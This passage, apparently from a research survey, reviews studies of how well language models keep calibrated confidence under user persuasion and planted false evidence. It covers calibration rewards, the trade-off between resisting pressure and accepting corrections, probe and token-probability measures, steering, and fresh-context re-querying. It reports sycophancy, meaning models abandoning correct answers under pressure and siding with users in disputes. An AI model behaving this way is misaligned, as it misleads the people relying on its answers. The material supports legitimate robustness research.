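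Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, each with several paragraphs of text. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would sometimes lack evidence. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
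| Starting model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Rewarded for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, and also improved discrimination. Part of the gain carried over to unfamiliar questions, but ECE on those questions was still seven times as high as on HotpotQA.

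*ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier score to the probabilities of the confidence tokens during fine-tuning, and *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the reward to the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, and the resulting models tended to err towards underconfidence. This could suit a system where letting an error through is much worse than reviewing an answer. The training algorithm also matters. Bereket and Leskovec found that standard GRPO can make a model overconfident even with a reward designed to prevent it.

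No published study appears to have tested a model trained this way against persuasion or attack. The proof that honest confidence earns the most reward doesn't guarantee that calibration would survive them, because a model learns from the rewards it receives in training. Training on examples with missing paragraphs can teach a model to lower its confidence when evidence is absent, but not when someone has planted false evidence. Developers could add persuasive conversations to the training, and MTCal's results suggest that this might work, but it hasn't been tried.

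### Resisting pressure while accepting evidence

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (August 2026), Ma, Zou and colleagues tested how training a model to keep its answers, a seemingly more direct defence, affects its willingness to accept corrections. They used four question sets covering common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact checking and arithmetic. When a model's first answer was right, a user suggested a wrong one and asked if the model was sure. When its first answer was wrong, it received a note with evidence for the right one. The table shows average results before any extra training.

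| | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected an error after a reference note | Corrected an error when the user claimed the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3-8B gave up far fewer right answers than the others but corrected nearly as many errors, so a model can be good at both keeping right answers and correcting errors. But training for one often harmed the other. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO) to teach each model to keep right answers under pressure. On the fact-checking questions, this reduced the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave up right answers by 32.9 points, but it also reduced the rate at which the model corrected errors by 53.7 points after a reference note and 48.9 points after the user's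 claim.

The training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, the model also became less willing to accept at least one form of evidence, though some of these losses were small, the smallest just over one point. In the other three, the model improved on both measures. Qwen3-8B gave up more right answers on all four question sets after the training. Training models to yield less and accept evidence at the same time helped, but 7 of the 16 combinations still showed a trade-off between the two.

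One likely reason is that the training examples for resisting pressure always reward keeping the first answer, so a model can satisfy them by never changing its mind, without learning to tell an empty objection from evidence. Ma and colleagues also found that yielding to pressure and accepting evidence rely on many of the same parts of the model. On the questions about misconceptions, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding were also among the 50 most involved in accepting evidence. The average changes that pressure and evidence caused in the model's activations also pointed in similar directions. Suppressing one behaviour is therefore likely to weaken the other.

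Ma and colleagues propose that developers aim for selectivity, reducing yielding while preserving the ability to update, and that they measure both. In an experiment they call preliminary, they also tried to separate the two behaviours inside the model. They removed from each behaviour's direction the part it shares with the other's, then steered the model with what was left. Steering improved both responses to evidence without increasing yielding in 5 of 36 settings before this change and in 10 after it. If each of the three measures were equally likely to rise or fall, 4 or 5 settings would pass, so the first result is no better than chance and the second is a modest improvement.

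The study measured whether models changed their answers, not whether they were calibrated, and it used only true evidence. A model that accepts every reference note would score perfectly on correcting errors, but it would also accept any false note an adversary planted. Still, the study used a two-sided test, which earlier work lacked, including the fine-tuning by Huang and colleagues that made models keep their answers through four rounds of persuasion.

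### Other measures of confidence

If pressure distorts one measure of confidence, an operator might switch to another. Without pressure, token probability often looks like the best choice. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared measures on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probability was the best calibrated, followed by agreement among samples, expressions such as "probably", and lastly stated numbers.

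Persuasion can change this ranking. *Not One Belief* compared four measures on the same 195 trivia questions before and after a user pushed Qwen2.5-7B towards a wrong answer. One was a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state to estimate whether its answer is right. The researcher trained the probe on first answers and left it unchanged after that.

| | AUROC before → after | ECE before → after |
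|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.852 → 0.862 | 0.220 → 0.203 |
| Token probability | 0.852 → 0.630 | 0.230 → 0.411 |
| Probe | 0.848 → 0.649 | 0.118 → 0.260 |
| Stated confidence | 0.564 → 0.729 | 0.497 → 0.375 |

Token probability and the probe separated right answers from wrong ones well until the user applied pressure. P(True) held up best. Stated confidence had a lower ECE after the pressure, but its absolute level was no more trustworthy, since it averaged about 30 points below accuracy both before and after.

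The results for P(True) and stated confidence may not hold across studies, even for the same model. Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, and persuasion raised ECE from 0.314 to 0.383 for P(True) and from 0.436 to 0.582 for stated confidence. The two studies used different prompts and persuasive messages. P(True) also did badly with planted passages in the tests by Liu, Wang and colleagues, so switching to it is not a reliable defence.

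When the user asked again and Qwen2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer, the probe's estimate that the answer was right rose by 0.32 on average, even on questions that were not in the probe's training data. The probe seems to have tracked whether the model kept its answer more than whether the answer was right. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern, but four other models did not show it reliably on new questions. MTCal also uses internal states but stayed calibrated under persuasion, probably because its training included persuasive conversations. Access to a model's internals is therefore not enough to keep a confidence measure calibrated under pressure, and the same caution applies to the classifiers that Zhou and colleagues built from internal states.

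Semantic entropy is a refinement of agreement among samples. It groups sampled answers by meaning, so that "Washington" and "George Washington" count as one, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. If a share $p_c$ of the samples falls in group $c$, then

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

Semantic entropy is 0 when five samples all mean the same thing and 0.50 when one of the five differs. *Semantic Energy* (2025) notes that semantic entropy, like simple agreement, rates a wrong answer as reliable when every sample repeats it. In a test from *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) that applied no pressure, its AUROC was only 0.58 on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, while probes reached 0.77 to 0.92.

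Persuasion could cause the same failure, because all the samples come from a conversation that contains the persuasive text. If the model adopts the text's claim in every sample, the entropy will be zero. *Not One Belief* discusses semantic entropy but does not measure it, and predicts that it would behave much like token probability. In Zhang and colleagues' results, SC changed less under persuasion than token probability did, but it was already poorly calibrated before persuasion.

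### Controlling expressed uncertainty from inside

Researchers can also raise or lower a model's stated confidence by adding a direction to its internal activations. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, this had a strong effect at a position just after the answer, particularly in layers 21 to 25.

An operator could use such a direction to correct overconfidence. Adding the same amount to every input would have the same weakness as using a single temperature, so the amount would have to depend on a reliable estimate of whether the answer is right. *Not One Belief* describes work by Miao and Ungar that uses a probe to make this estimate and steers stated confidence towards it. If pressure makes the probe's estimate wrong, the corrected percentage will be wrong too.

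Comparing two measures of confidence might instead reveal an attack that affects only one of them. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence and calibrated token probability correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, so they carry partly different information. But such weakly correlated measures will often disagree without an attack, so treating every disagreement as a sign of one would cause many false alarms.

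### Asking again in a fresh context

A model cannot erase earlier text from a conversation, but an operator can put the same question to a fresh copy without the persuasive text. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this approach on 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about cleaning. Each prompt gave both sides and labelled one as the user's, and the researchers swapped the labels to measure how much the model favoured the user.

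GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B both favoured the user's side on average. When told not to be sycophantic, Qwen remained strongly biased and GPT-4.1 became biased against the user. The researchers then gave each model the verdict of a fresh copy that had seen the user and the other person identified only by random letters. GPT-4.1 followed this verdict in 79% of cases, and its bias fell well below its level with instructions alone.

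Some bias remained because the model could overrule its copy. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. Using the fresh copy's answer directly would remove the effect of the labels, but someone still has to decide what to leave out of the copy's prompt. The researchers prepared these prompts themselves because the models rarely asked for a second opinion on the disputes and often omitted necessary information when they did. Each check also requires at least one more model call, which adds expense and delay. The experiment measured which side a model took, so it doesn't show how well calibrated a fresh copy's confidence would be.

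At best, a fresh context returns the model to what it would have said without the pressure, including its original mistakes. *Not One Belief* took 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice and asked them again in a new chat. The model got none of them right. When given the option to abstain, it declined 94% of these questions, but also 62% of those it had answered correctly. Adding a retrieved sentence that contained the right answer corrected about two thirds of the errors. An operator who hides everything the user or a document adds from the model would also hide such corrections.

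The method fails when the task depends on the suspect material. If someone has planted a false delivery date in a contract, a fresh copy of the model without the contract can't determine when delivery is due, and a copy with the contract will read the false date. Removing documents in general would also reduce accuracy. The *ClashEval* results for GPT-4o imply an accuracy of roughly 18% with a wrong document, against 46.7% with none and 94.1% with a correct one. On those figures, answering without documents would improve accuracy only if more than about 63% of them were false.
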